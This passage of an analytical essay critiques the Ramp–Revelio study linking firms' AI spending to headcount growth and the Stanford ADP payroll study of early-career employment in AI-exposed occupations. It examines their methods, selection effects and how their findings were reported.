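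The headline result is weak evidence about adopters as a whole, because about 95% of their employees work at light adopters, where a change too small for the study to detect could outweigh the gain at heavy adopters. The evidence is consistent with AI-buying firms together having added several thousand jobs or lost several thousand.

### Headcount and hiring

Public accounts of the study often describe its results more broadly than its tables support. Kharazian's announcement begins its main finding with "Firms that adopt AI grow headcount 10.2%", then adds that heavy adopters account for all of the gain. The average rise across all 5,633 adopters, counting each firm once, is only about 2.5% when the estimates for heavy adopters and other adopters are combined. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also attributes 10% growth to firms that adopted AI, before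 explaining that the heaviest spenders drove the effect.

The word "grow" can also mislead, because 10.2% is the difference between adopters and firms that had not yet adopted AI, not the adopters' own growth rate. If similar firms without AI would have grown by 9%, a 10.2% effect means that the adopters grew by about 20%. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) mistakenly reported that the bottom two thirds of adopters "saw no headcount growth at all". The study found no *extra* growth at those firms, whose median headcount had risen by 5.4% in the year before adoption.

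A more important slip is describing growth in headcount as growth in hiring. Kharazian writes both that entry-level headcount grew 12% and that "Entry-level hiring grew 12%". Fortune repeated the second version. Big Technology and the human-resources publication HRD also put hiring in their headlines, *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* and *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*. The study did not estimate hiring. Kharazian and colleagues note that Revelio's job histories could be used to measure hires and departures, but they report only headcounts and shares of headcount.

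Even if extra hiring explained the whole 12% rise in the number of entry-level workers, hiring itself would have risen by a different percentage. A firm with ten entry-level workers that normally hires four and loses four each year would need to hire 5.2, on average, to finish the year with 11.2. That is 30% more hiring than usual. Fewer departures or slower promotion could also produce the same rise in headcount with no extra hiring, because promoted workers leave the entry-level group.

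Hiring can also fall sharply while headcount barely moves. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used Revelio data to study 5,414 multinational firms that were already customers of GitHub, a platform for managing software code. They compared firms by when a scheduled contract review gave them a convenient chance to buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Among firms that adopted it sooner because of this timing, technical hiring was 29% lower after a year, at about 39 people a quarter instead of 55. They found no meaningful change in departures or in total technical headcount, since 16 fewer hires a quarter is a small change in a workforce averaging 8,000.

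Those firms are much larger than Ramp's heavy adopters, so both results can be true. The Raymond and Dillon result is more relevant to light adopters, where hiring might fall without changing headcount, at least for a while. This matters most to people looking for their first job, because a firm that keeps all its junior staff but stops recruiting has no openings for them, even though its headcount is unchanged.

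Kharazian and colleagues write that their preferred results show no evidence that AI adoption is producing layoffs, but headcount doesn't show how many people a firm laid off. A firm that lays off 10 people and hires 15 records a net gain of five.

### How the authors explain the growth

Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the gains build over time because firms have to learn how to use AI. In their account, companies first find uses for the tools and fit them into daily work, then invest and hire. Kharazian told HRD that workforce changes also take time to work through an organisation.

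The rising monthly estimates fit this account but do not establish it. Headcount accumulates, so a firm that hires one extra person every quarter after adopting AI will pull further ahead each quarter without learning anything. Learning should make the gap widen faster over time. The estimate rises by about 0.006 a month in the first three months, 0.017 in the next three, 0.020 up to month 12 and 0.015 up to month 18. That looks more like a delay of a few months followed by steady growth than a long period of learning. The pace picks up again after month 18, but those months have the fewest firms.

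The Ramp–Revelio study also argues that there is a threshold, with gains coming from sustained spending on more advanced tools, such as coding agents, and not from basic chat subscriptions alone. But the study divides firms by rank into a top third and the rest, which cannot show whether gains start at a particular level of spending or increase gradually with it. Firms in the two groups also differ greatly in size, so the apparent effect of spending might partly be a difference between small and large firms.

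The growth also looks large relative to the spending. The average heavy adopter initially spent roughly $11,000 a year on AI, while three additional employees at the group's mean salary would cost about $375,000 a year. For this reason, Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, doubt that the spending caused the growth. If it did, either AI made expansion much more profitable, or the initial spending is a poor measure of how much the firms came to rely on AI.

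Kharazian attributes the rise in entry-level jobs to firms wanting people who already use AI well, and says students and recent graduates are a natural place to find them. Hiring managers described this during the research, according to Kharazian. The study does not measure AI skills, and its entry-level group includes workers of any age. If firms had mainly sought new graduates, we might expect the share of staff with a bachelor's degree to rise, but the increase at heavy adopters was 0.38 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Ordinary expansion could also add junior jobs, for instance when a young company with a finished product starts hiring sales and support staff.

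Kharazian offers a broader explanation for small firms, a version of the productivity effect. A company without its own engineering or finance team may once have had to pay several new salaries before it could build software or analyse its accounts. If AI lowers that initial cost, the company can enter new lines of business and then hire people to run them. For the Information sector, Kharazian and colleagues similarly suggest that cheaper coding makes it worthwhile to expand the whole firm, including its sales and administrative staff. The study doesn't report whether heavy adopters launched more products or increased their revenue, which researchers would need to know to test either idea.

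In the letter, Kharazian says lower fixed costs are the likely mechanism, but in the paper's conclusion, Kharazian and colleagues describe the mechanism as unresolved. They list faster product development, more productive sales teams, automated customer support and new business lines as possibilities, and write that they do not know which produced the growth.

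## Whether AI adoption caused the hiring

AI caused the faster growth of heavy adopters only if, without AI, they would have grown like the firms that adopted later. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that adoption is "highly selected", meaning firms that buy AI already differ from the rest in ways that affect hiring. They chose their comparison group to deal with this. Critics have pointed out some remaining problems, and others are evident from the study's own tables and rules.

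### Growing firms buy AI

Suppose a software start-up with 15 employees raises $5 million in March. In April it buys coding agents for its engineers, and over the next year it hires ten people, as it had promised its investors. AI spending rises before headcount, but the investment caused both. A large new contract could have the same effect.

Comparing adopters with not-yet adopters removes fixed differences between firms, such as a constant gap in size, but not the effect of an event that reaches one firm in 2024 and another in 2025, such as a funding round. If funding prompts start-ups to buy AI, some not-yet adopters are firms still waiting for funding, and they will grow more slowly until it arrives. This is a serious concern because venture-backed firms are more than three times as common among adopters as among never-adopters.

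The gradual rise in headcount fits both explanations. Kharazian attributes it to firms learning to use AI, but a start-up that spends a funding round over a year or two would also hire gradually. Kharazian and colleagues argue that their interpretation is supported by the fact that the most intensive users gained the most. But a newly funded firm can afford both more AI per employee and more employees.

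Kharazian addressed the question about selection in an interview with HRD, saying that adopters' growth speeds up after they buy AI, even when the comparison firms had been growing about as fast, and told Fortune much the same in August. This reasonably answers the objection that adopters merely kept growing at their old pace, but it does not rule out other causes of faster growth, such as a funding round.

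Two tests would help. Commercial databases record the dates of many funding rounds, so researchers could leave out firms that raised money within a year of adopting AI. They could also use Ramp's records to find when each firm first paid for an ordinary product, such as sales software, and repeat the calculation with that date instead of the AI adoption date. If headcount rose just as much after those purchases, the AI estimate would mostly reflect that growing firms buy things. Kharazian and colleagues report neither test. They tried adding firm-level controls, including earlier growth, but left them out because the controls barely improved the match between the groups before adoption.

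Better evidence would come from something that affects when a firm buys AI but not how fast it grows. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub customers used the dates of scheduled contract reviews this way and found less technical hiring, though the firms it studied were much larger.

Paul Roetzer is the chief executive of SmarterX, which publishes research on AI in business. In the company's *True or False*, Roetzer argues that fast-growing firms have always hired people, so the question is whether they now hire as many as they would have three years ago. A company growing by 40% might add 30 employees where it once would have added 300. Roetzer calls the research "basically meaningless" without an answer to that question.

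This goes too far, because the study compares adopters with similar firms over the same months. But if AI has reduced the number of people every growing firm needs, including firms whose staff use free tools, both groups would hire less and the comparison would not show the effect. Data on sales would show whether firms now add fewer jobs for each extra dollar of revenue.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues see promise in comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but they warn that anticipation is one difficulty. A firm that plans to buy AI might delay hiring until it knows how much work the software can do. If firms in the comparison group do this, the comparison will overstate how much faster adopters grow. Excluding comparison firms that are within six months of adopting would show how much these delays affect the result.

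### Growth before adoption

To check for parallel trends, Kharazian and colleagues estimate the gap between adopters and comparison firms in each of 11 earlier months, from −12 to −2, and count how many gaps differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Months that differ significantly, out of 11 | Heavy vs future heavy adopters | Light vs future light adopters | Heavy vs never-adopters | Light vs never-adopters |
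|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Entry-level | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Above entry level | 1 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Managers and above | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

In 11 tests at the 5% level, chance would produce about half a false alarm on average. If the months were independent, three or more false alarms would occur only 1.5% of the time, and two or more about 10% of the time. But a firm's headcount changes little from one month to the next, and the study compares every month with the same baseline, month −1. False alarms therefore tend to come in groups, so the chance of three or more is higher than 1.5%.

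The wider pattern is harder to attribute to chance. The study's main table covers 17 outcomes, including job categories and levels of education, which makes 187 monthly tests for each group. Chance alone would produce about nine significant results per group. Light adopters have four and heavy adopters have 24, more than half of them in the counts of staff with bachelor's degrees, MBAs and law degrees. The outcomes overlap, so the tests are not 187 separate pieces of evidence, but heavy adopters, the group behind the headline finding, still do worst on this check.

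Kharazian and colleagues call the result for heavy adopters "less clean", though they still take confidence from the low counts for most outcomes. They also plot the headcounts of adopters and not-yet adopters, which follow each other closely before adoption. That plot combines heavy and light adopters and uses average headcount, so large firms dominate it. Heavy adopters employ only about 5% of adopters' staff, so their headcount could have followed a different path without visibly moving the line.

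The evidence for the months long before adoption is also weaker than it looks. A firm needs only three months of qualifying data before adoption to be included, so the estimates for a year before adoption come only from firms with longer records.

Some of the results pass the check. When heavy adopters are compared with never-adopters, the entry-level estimates show no significant difference in the months before adoption, and the gain is 11.5%, close to the 12% in the preferred comparison. The Information sector, where the gain is 13.4%, also shows no significant difference before adoption. These results make it less likely that a long-running difference in growth produced the finding, but they don't rule out the effect of a funding round that coincided with AI adoption.

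A steady earlier trend is also too small to explain the whole effect, though it could account for part of it. By month 12, heavy adopters are 18.8 log points ahead of the comparison firms, a gain of about 1.4 points a month since month −1. If they had already been pulling away at that rate, they would have gained about 16 points on the comparison firms in the 11 months up to month −1. But their median growth in the year before adoption was only 8.9% in total, and the comparison firms were presumably growing too.

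### How wrong the parallel-trends assumption could be

A count of significant months leaves out the size and direction of the differences. Shortly before adoption, headcounts have had little time to diverge, so a gap of half a percent might be significant. A year before adoption, the gap might have to be several percent to be significant.

The econometricians Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a sensitivity analysis that uses this information. Researchers who apply it do not assume that trends would have stayed parallel. They work out how far the trends would have to diverge after adoption before the result disappeared. In one version, they assume that

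|δ(*t* + 1) − δ(*t*)| ≤ *M* × (the largest monthly change in δ before adoption),

where δ(*t*) is the gap between the two groups that would have existed in month *t* without AI. Setting *M* to 1 allows the groups to drift apart after adoption as fast as they ever did before it. Setting *M* to 2 allows them to drift twice as fast.

For example, suppose the largest monthly change before adoption was 0.5 log points. With *M* at 1, the groups could have drifted 6.5 points apart in the 13 months from month −1 to month 12 even without AI, which would leave at least 12.3 of the estimated 18.8 points. The effect could disappear only if *M* reached about 2.9. If the largest earlier change was 1.5 points instead, the effect could disappear with *M* just below 1. A full analysis would also allow for sampling error, which lowers these limits.

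Kharazian and colleagues do not report this analysis, although it would need no new data. Readers would still have to decide which value of *M* is plausible. A funding round can change a small firm's growth abruptly, so it would be sensible to consider values well above 1.

### Each firm's own trend as the benchmark

Earlier research gives another reason to suspect selection. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023) found that US firms using AI, robotics, cloud computing or specialised software were larger than other firms of the same age and industry. But they were already large and growing faster before those technologies became widely available, which suggests that adoption did not cause their size. The Ramp–Revelio data begin in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, so researchers could check whether firms that adopted AI heavily in 2024 were already growing faster in 2021 and 2022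 than those that became heavy adopters in 2025.

Economists at Denmark's central bank accounted for firms' earlier growth differently and found the opposite result (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, 2026). They used an official survey to identify Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023, and tracked their employment through a register of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. Relative to non-adopters in the same industry, adopters' employment had fallen about 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

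The whole decline came from adopters with fewer than the equivalent of 100 full-time employees, which ended up about 15% below trend. The gains in the Ramp–Revelio study also came from firms of this size. The Danish firms shrank relative to trend because they recruited less, not because more people left.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, since the same business strategy may determine both a firm's use of AI and its employment. Few firms sustain rapid growth, so a firm that expanded quickly in 2021 and 2022 would probably have fallen below the path projected in their benchmark anyway. If adopters had been growing faster than other firms, this slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The Ramp–Revelio design could lead to the opposite error of attributing growth to AI that would have happened without it.

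The two studies also cover different countries, identify adopters differently and compare them with different firms, so the choice of benchmark may not explain why the results disagree. But the Danish result makes it harder to conclude that AI generally causes small adopters to grow.

### Spending per employee and the date of adoption

The study classifies firms by their AI spending after adoption divided by their headcount before adoption. Suppose two ten-person firms both buy a $20 monthly subscription for every employee. One hires nobody and spends $200 a month, or $20 per original employee. The other hires five people in the month it adopts AI and spends $300, or $30 per original employee. The second firm looks like a heavier user of AI only because it was hiring.

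If subscriptions for new hires accounted for much of the result, heavy adopters would pull ahead almost at once, since the study uses only the first three months of spending. The estimated effect is 0.3% in the month of adoption and 2% in month 3, or about half a person at a firm of 27. These subscriptions can therefore directly explain little of the later growth, although firms that were already hiring in those months may have kept hiring.

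The same formula also affects the comparison group, though the effect would not show in the early months. Suppose two firms each have 20 employees in January 2024 and start spending $400 a month on AI a year later. By then, one has grown to 40 employees and spends $10 per employee, while the other still has 20 and spends $20. If the dividing line is $15 per employee, only the firm that didn't grow counts as a future heavy adopter. Growing firms would therefore tend to end up in the comparison group for light adopters instead of the one for heavy adopters, making heavy adoption look better and light adoption look worse. The distortion could increase over time because the comparison firms have longer to grow.

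The study's own results are mixed on this. In the preferred comparison, the estimates for heavy and light adopters differ by 10.3 log points. The difference shrinks to 5.5 points when both groups are compared with never-adopters, which have no intensity score. But heavy adopters had higher median growth than light adopters in the year before they adopted, so the formula can't have filled the comparison group with firms that weren't growing. Classifying every firm by its headcount at an earlier, fixed date would show how much the formula affects the estimates.

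The date of adoption may also depend on growth, because a firm with more staff is more likely to pass $100 a month. A dispute about scientists' use of AI, which did not involve the Ramp–Revelio study, shows what can go wrong when the outcome being measured affects the recorded adoption date. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) re-examined a study that had found researchers posting more papers after they began using AI. That study dated adoption to the first month in which software flagged at least one of a researcher's abstracts as AI-assisted.

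If the software flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, that is 10% for one paper and 41% for five. The software therefore tends to date a researcher's adoption of AI to a busy month. The months before contain no flagged papers, so they tend to be quiet. Output then appears to rise after adoption even if AI has no effect.

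Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 researchers whose output did not depend on AI, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The standard test found a positive effect in 99.8% of runs when they dated adoption by each researcher's first flag, and in 4.9% when they used random dates. They also replaced the AI detector with a search for ordinary words such as "data" and "paper", and found an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.36 in their reproduction of the original result.

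In their model, this bias appears immediately and then stays flat. The Ramp–Revelio estimates instead start near zero and climb for two years. Heavy adopters also spend far more than $100 a month on average, so one extra subscription would seldom change when they count as adopters. But monthly paper counts in the simulation vary independently, while a company's growth can last for years. If a long hiring spree prompted a firm to buy AI, the resulting bias could build gradually. Applying the placebo idea to ordinary software purchases would test for this too.

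### Firms that shrink or leave

A firm is in the sample only in months when it has at least five employees and spends at least $5,000 through Ramp. This can hide job losses among small firms. Suppose ten adopters have six employees each, and one shrinks to four while the others stay the same. The average change in log headcount across all ten is about −4 log points. But the firm with four employees drops out of the sample, and the average for the remaining nine is zero.

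Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a similar problem in their payroll data. They follow only employers present throughout and note that surviving firms may grow faster than others. Employment in their sample does grow faster than in national statistics.

Firm survival could bias the Ramp–Revelio comparison in either direction. An adopter that fails eight months after buying AI disappears from the later estimates, which makes adoption look better. The comparison group consists of future adopters, which had to survive and stay with Ramp long enough to adopt. Excluding firms that failed before they could adopt makes adoption look worse.

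The study does not report how many firms leave the sample after adopting AI, or how many leave the comparison group. Revelio's headcounts do not depend on Ramp, so researchers could keep following firms that reduce their Ramp spending or change provider. They could also keep firms that fall below five employees after entering the sample.

### Missing and outdated profiles

Online profiles are a less direct measure of employment than payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention concerns about who appears in social media records and why people choose to report their jobs. Junior staff may be less likely to keep a profile, but this does not affect the percentage change if the share without one stays constant.

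A change in profile coverage at adopting firms would be more of a problem. Suppose a company has 30 employees, 20 of whom have profiles, and Revelio counts each profile as 1.5 people. If two existing employees create profiles, the estimated headcount rises 10%, to 33, even though the company hired no one. A company trying to attract customers or recruits might well encourage its staff to join LinkedIn, though nobody has shown that this happened more often at heavy adopters.

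Someone who loses a job may also leave it on their profile for longer than the four months between the end of the data and publication. If AI adoption increased departures, the data would miss some of them. Matching even a few hundred of the firms to payroll or tax records would show whether the errors differ between adopters and the comparison group.

### Percentages of small numbers

The 10.2% estimate for total headcount uses an ordinary logarithm and is unaffected by zeros, because every firm in the sample has at least five employees. The entry-level and occupational estimates add one to each count before taking the logarithm, which can make them quite inaccurate for small firms. If a firm goes from two entry-level workers to three, its entry-level workforce grows by 50%, but the formula gives 33%.

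Revelio's weights add to the problem. A firm that goes from no entry-level workers to one gains 69 log points, but it gains 110 if Revelio counts its first entry-level profile as two people.

Researchers could avoid the problem with a Poisson regression, a method for counts that accepts zeros and estimates the percentage change in the average number of workers. They could also estimate separately whether a firm has any entry-level staff. For now, the entry-level share of staff is a partial check because it uses no logarithm. That share rose at heavy adopters, which supports the direction of the entry-level finding, but the increase was only just statistically significant.

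### Ramp's customers and the companies' interests

All the firms in the study use Ramp, including those in the comparison groups, so Ramp's unusual customer base does not by itself explain why heavy adopters grew faster. But the customer base does limit which other firms the result applies to. Kharazian and colleagues say their sample probably leans towards knowledge work and firms that adopt technology quickly. The heavy adopters are also mostly small and adopted early, and the firms with the most to gain from AI may have been the first to buy it.

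The result is especially weak evidence about large technology companies, because the heavy adopters in the study average 27 employees. Kharazian told Fortune that large technology companies overhired during the pandemic and are now correcting for it, with some blaming AI, while AI-using firms that did not overhire keep growing. That may be right, but the study cannot show why a company with 200,000 employees is cutting jobs.

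Ramp has a commercial reason beyond publicity to welcome the result, since it publishes an AI spending index and would like that spending to look important. It says its content follows strict editorial guidelines. The paper's acknowledgments include several outside economists who gave feedback, among them Nick Bloom of Stanford and Noah Smith, who later cited the study in Noahpinion. Their feedback does not mean that they endorse the findings. Rerunning the analysis would require firm-level records from both Ramp and Revelio.

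The paper reports much of the evidence readers need to criticise it, including the null result for light adopters, the statistically significant estimates for months before adoption, and the large differences between adopters and other firms.

Kharazian wrote on the day of publication that the study was "not final" and that later versions would examine how hiring is changing. Kharazian and colleagues plan to add newer adopters and follow firms for more than 24 months. The extra data will make the late estimates more precise, but it will not separate the effect of AI from the effect of funding rounds unless the study's design also changes.

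### What the comparison establishes

Heavy adopters in this sample grew faster after they started paying for AI than similar firms that started later. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and probably too large to be due only to earlier growth continuing at a steady pace.

This is useful evidence against the idea that small firms quickly shrink once they spend heavily on AI. If heavy adoption had reduced headcount by 5%, other causes would have had to raise it by about 16% over the same period. That is possible for firms that had just received funding, but it would be a lot for the average firm. An effect of zero is easier to believe, because other causes, such as funding, would then have to account for only the 10%. The study cannot show how much of the 10% they do account for.

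Kharazian advises young people choosing between two similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, because it is more likely to grow. For heavy adopters, that could be good advice even if AI has no effect on growth, since heavy spending on AI may be a sign that a firm is about to expand. Kharazian also tells business owners who have tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it", but that advice makes sense only if AI caused the growth.

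## The Stanford payroll study and its 13% figure

Kharazian and colleagues knew which firms paid for AI but had to estimate those firms' headcounts from online profiles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had payroll records that show each worker's employer, age and base salary, but not whether the employer uses AI. They therefore compared young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work with those in occupations where it can do little.

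### The payroll records

ADP handles payroll for about one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), but the study uses only some of its records. The team kept firms with data in every month from January 2021 to the end of the sample, so that employment would not appear to rise or fall just because ADP gained or lost customers. They counted only full-time workers under 70 at those firms, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, covers only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular occupations.

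ADP sorts its customers' job titles into more than 7,000 standard ones and assigns each to an occupation in the government's classification. The Stanford team used these occupations to match workers to the exposure scores. The least exposed fifth of occupations includes cleaners, labourers and home health aides. Registered nurses and truck drivers are in the middle, and software developers and customer service agents are among the most exposed.

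About 30% of workers have no job title on record. The 2025 versions of the paper left them out, while the August 2026 version fills many of the gaps using the title the same worker had in another month. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth was 12% below its November 2022 level with the gaps filled, and 8% below without. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the method of filling gaps does not drive their findings. Employment does fall with or without it, but filling the gaps accounts for about a third of the 12% fall.

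### Comparing occupations within the same firm

The 13% comes from a regression that the team ran separately for each of six age groups. Leaving out the notation for individual months and fifths, it is

log E[*y*(*f*, *q*, *t*)] = *α*(*f*, *q*) + *β*(*f*, *t*) + *γ*(*q*, *t*),

where *y* is the number of workers of that age that firm *f* employs in exposure fifth *q* in month *t*, and E means the expected value. The term *α* allows each firm to have its own usual mix of occupations, so a software company can always have more programmers than a hotel does. The term *β* is the firm-by-month control. It takes a separate value for every firm in every month and raises or lowers all five groups at that firm in the same proportion. What remains is *γ*, the change in a fifth's employment since October 2022 compared with the change in the least exposed fifth at the same firms.

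Suppose a hospital group has 40 young workers in highly exposed clerical jobs and 20 in the least exposed jobs, such as cleaning. Three years later it has 42 and 24. Clerical employment has grown by 5% and cleaning by 20%, so clerical employment is 12.5% lower than if it had kept pace with cleaning (1.05 divided by 1.20 is 0.875). If the hospital group had doubled in size and ended up with 84 and 48, the gap would still be 12.5%.

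The estimate therefore excludes firm-wide growth, whether it comes from a funding round, lower interest rates or AI, including the kind of growth that Kharazian and colleagues measured. Because each regression covers a single age group, a firm that stopped hiring young people for any job would not affect the estimate either. The method detects only shifts between more and less exposed occupations among a firm's young staff.

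It also applies mainly to large employers. The 2025 versions included only firms that employed at least ten people aged 22 to 25 every month and an average of about two in each exposure fifth. Since this age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the data, a typical firm would need more than 100 employees to qualify. Heavy adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study average 27 employees, so few of them would qualify. The Poisson regression also gives larger firms more influence on the result.

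### What the 13% measures

The 13% figure is a relative decline within firms, as of July 2025. It does not mean that entry-level or early-career employment fell by 13%.

The actual number of workers changed less. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between late 2022 and September 2025, while it rose in the other three fifths. Part of the relative decline therefore comes from growth among cleaners, care workers and others in the comparison group.

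Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell only 1.9% between November 2022 and June 2026. The two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI held about 57% of these workers at the start of the period. Their employment in those occupations fell about 11%, which took 6 percentage points off the total, but growth of about 10% in the less exposed occupations made up for most of that. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

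The figure also covers an age group whose members change each year. Someone who was 24 in 2022 had left the group by 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds can therefore fall without anyone losing a job, if firms hire fewer new graduates than they have employees turning 26.

### The six facts

The list of "six facts" in the paper's subtitle changed between 2025 and 2026. The table gives both lists, with figures from the November 2025 and August 2026 versions.

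| | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early-career employment fell in the most exposed occupations. Among software developers it fell nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. | No widespread job displacement. Total employment rose about 6% from November 2022, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth. |
| 2 | Total employment grew, but early-career employment stagnated. In the two most exposed fifths it fell 6%, while employment at ages 35 to 49 rose more than 8%. | Early-career employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. |
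| 3 | The declines occurred where AI automates work, not where it assists workers. | The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. |
| 4 | The relative decline remained within firms, at 13% and later 16%. | It came from reduced hiring, not more departures. |
| 5 | Employment changed more than pay. | Early-career employment fell about 10% for each standard deviation of automation. |
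| 6 | The pattern held in alternative samples. | Employment changed more than base pay. |

The evidence on automation comes from Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user mainly hands a task over to Claude, and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude, checks work or learns something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered both measures into one regression, along with how much people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was 9.8% lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. A standard deviation is roughly a typical distance between occupations. The difference was 3.6% at ages 26 to 30 and indistinguishable from zero at older ages. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers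 aged 41 to 49.

The team calls this its most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs. AI does explain it better than a general downturn in office work would. But the labels only classify conversations, so they don't show what happens to the job. A programmer who asks Claude to write a function has automated a task, and the employer may respond by hiring fewer programmers or by building more software.

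The 2026 version adds evidence on hiring. The team counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm where they had not worked the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from a firm. Both rates have fallen since 2022 in all age groups. The separation rate fell at least as much for young workers in highly exposed jobs as for their least exposed peers, whereas layoffs would have raised it. The employment gap between the two groups opened because hiring fell further in the highly exposed jobs. AI may therefore be making it harder to get a first job in an exposed occupation, but not harder to keep one.

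Pay has changed much less than employment, but the records cover only base salary. Bonuses and shares matter most in well-paid occupations that are also highly exposed to AI, so employers could have cut these without the change appearing in the data.

### From 13% to 19%

The 16% figure from November 2025 came from the same method as the 13% figure, but the 19% figure from August 2026 compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three, without firm-level controls. Employment fell 11% in the more exposed group and grew 10% in the less exposed group, so employment in the more exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

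Near the end of the appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report what happened to the original kind of estimate. In the table below, *p* is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

| Relative change within firms, ages 22 to 25, in log points | August 2025 version | Same rules for choosing firms, data to June 2026 | Looser rules, data to June 2026 |
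|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11.7 (*p* = 0.02) | −5.3 (*p* = 0.26) | −6.8 (*p* = 0.03) |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10.5 (*p* = 0.02) | −12.8 (*p* = 0.02) | −11.3 (*p* = 0.003) |

The estimate behind the 13% figure has therefore fallen by more than half, and under the original rules it is no longer statistically significant. The team says the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to its changes in data preparation, which included filling in job titles and better matching ADP's occupations to the exposure scores. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up. But if exposure to AI were driving the decline, we would expect the most exposed occupations to have fallen furthest behind, and within firms they no longer have. The difference between the two fifths could be due to chance.

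The new estimates also suggest that much of the decline comes from differences between firms. Without firm controls, the most exposed fifth had fallen about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed by June 2026. Within firms, the gap is only 5% to 7%. The two estimates use different samples, so they are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large between them would be expected if employers with many exposed young workers had hired fewer young people in every kind of job. AI could have caused that, but so could anything else that affected those employers, and the firm controls were meant to remove such effects.

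The 19% figure is easier to understand than the 13% and involves fewer choices, but it is open to more alternative explanations. The raw gap widened across the successive estimates, while the evidence that it exists within firms became weaker. Readers who see only the sequence of 13%, 16% and 19% would reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the evidence had become steadily stronger.

In the August 2026 summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put a different finding first: "We do not see widespread, economy-wide job displacement associated with AI." This is consistent with a large gap among young workers, because they are a small part of the workforce. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now update the main series every month. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reported for ADP that employment in AI-exposed occupations contracted in June 2026, though a fall in one month does not reverse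 the growth since 2022.

### Interest rates and over-hiring in technology

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have argued that the increases might explain the fall in young workers' employment better than AI does.

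Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using an existing measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs fell behind both in occupations with above-median sensitivity to rates and in those below the median. In the August 2026 data, adjusting for rate sensitivity narrows the gap between the top and bottom fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

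The team acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses. It is less detailed than the AI exposure scores and does not distinguish young workers from old. It is also based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which mostly worked through industries that make goods, so it may miss that higher rates in 2022 also made it harder for technology companies to raise money. The gap has kept widening since rates peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, though a slump in hiring can outlast its cause.

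Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a 2022 tax change added to the pressure by preventing firms from immediately deducting software development costs. These factors don't appear to explain the whole gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same result after removing all computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller gap after removing technology firms.

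That rules out a slump confined to tech, but not over-hiring of office staff across industries. A bank or retailer might also have taken on too many analysts and customer service agents in 2021. The firm controls would not remove the effect of this over-hiring, because it would change the mix of occupations within the firm.

### A decline that began too early

In the raw data, young workers in exposed occupations start to fall behind in late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few firms had reorganised work around it. AI systems could solve 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The tools of early 2023 therefore seem unlikely to have replaced many junior programmers.

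Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted much of this objection in their February note. With firm-level controls, the relative decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI. AI is a much more plausible cause of a decline that starts in 2024. But this reply relies on the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth, and that estimate shrank six months later.

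The decline also began before 2022. For the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a smaller set of firms from January 2018. Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office jobs survived the pandemic better than manual and service jobs. It then fell about 30 points, returning to its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and dropping about 17 points further after that.

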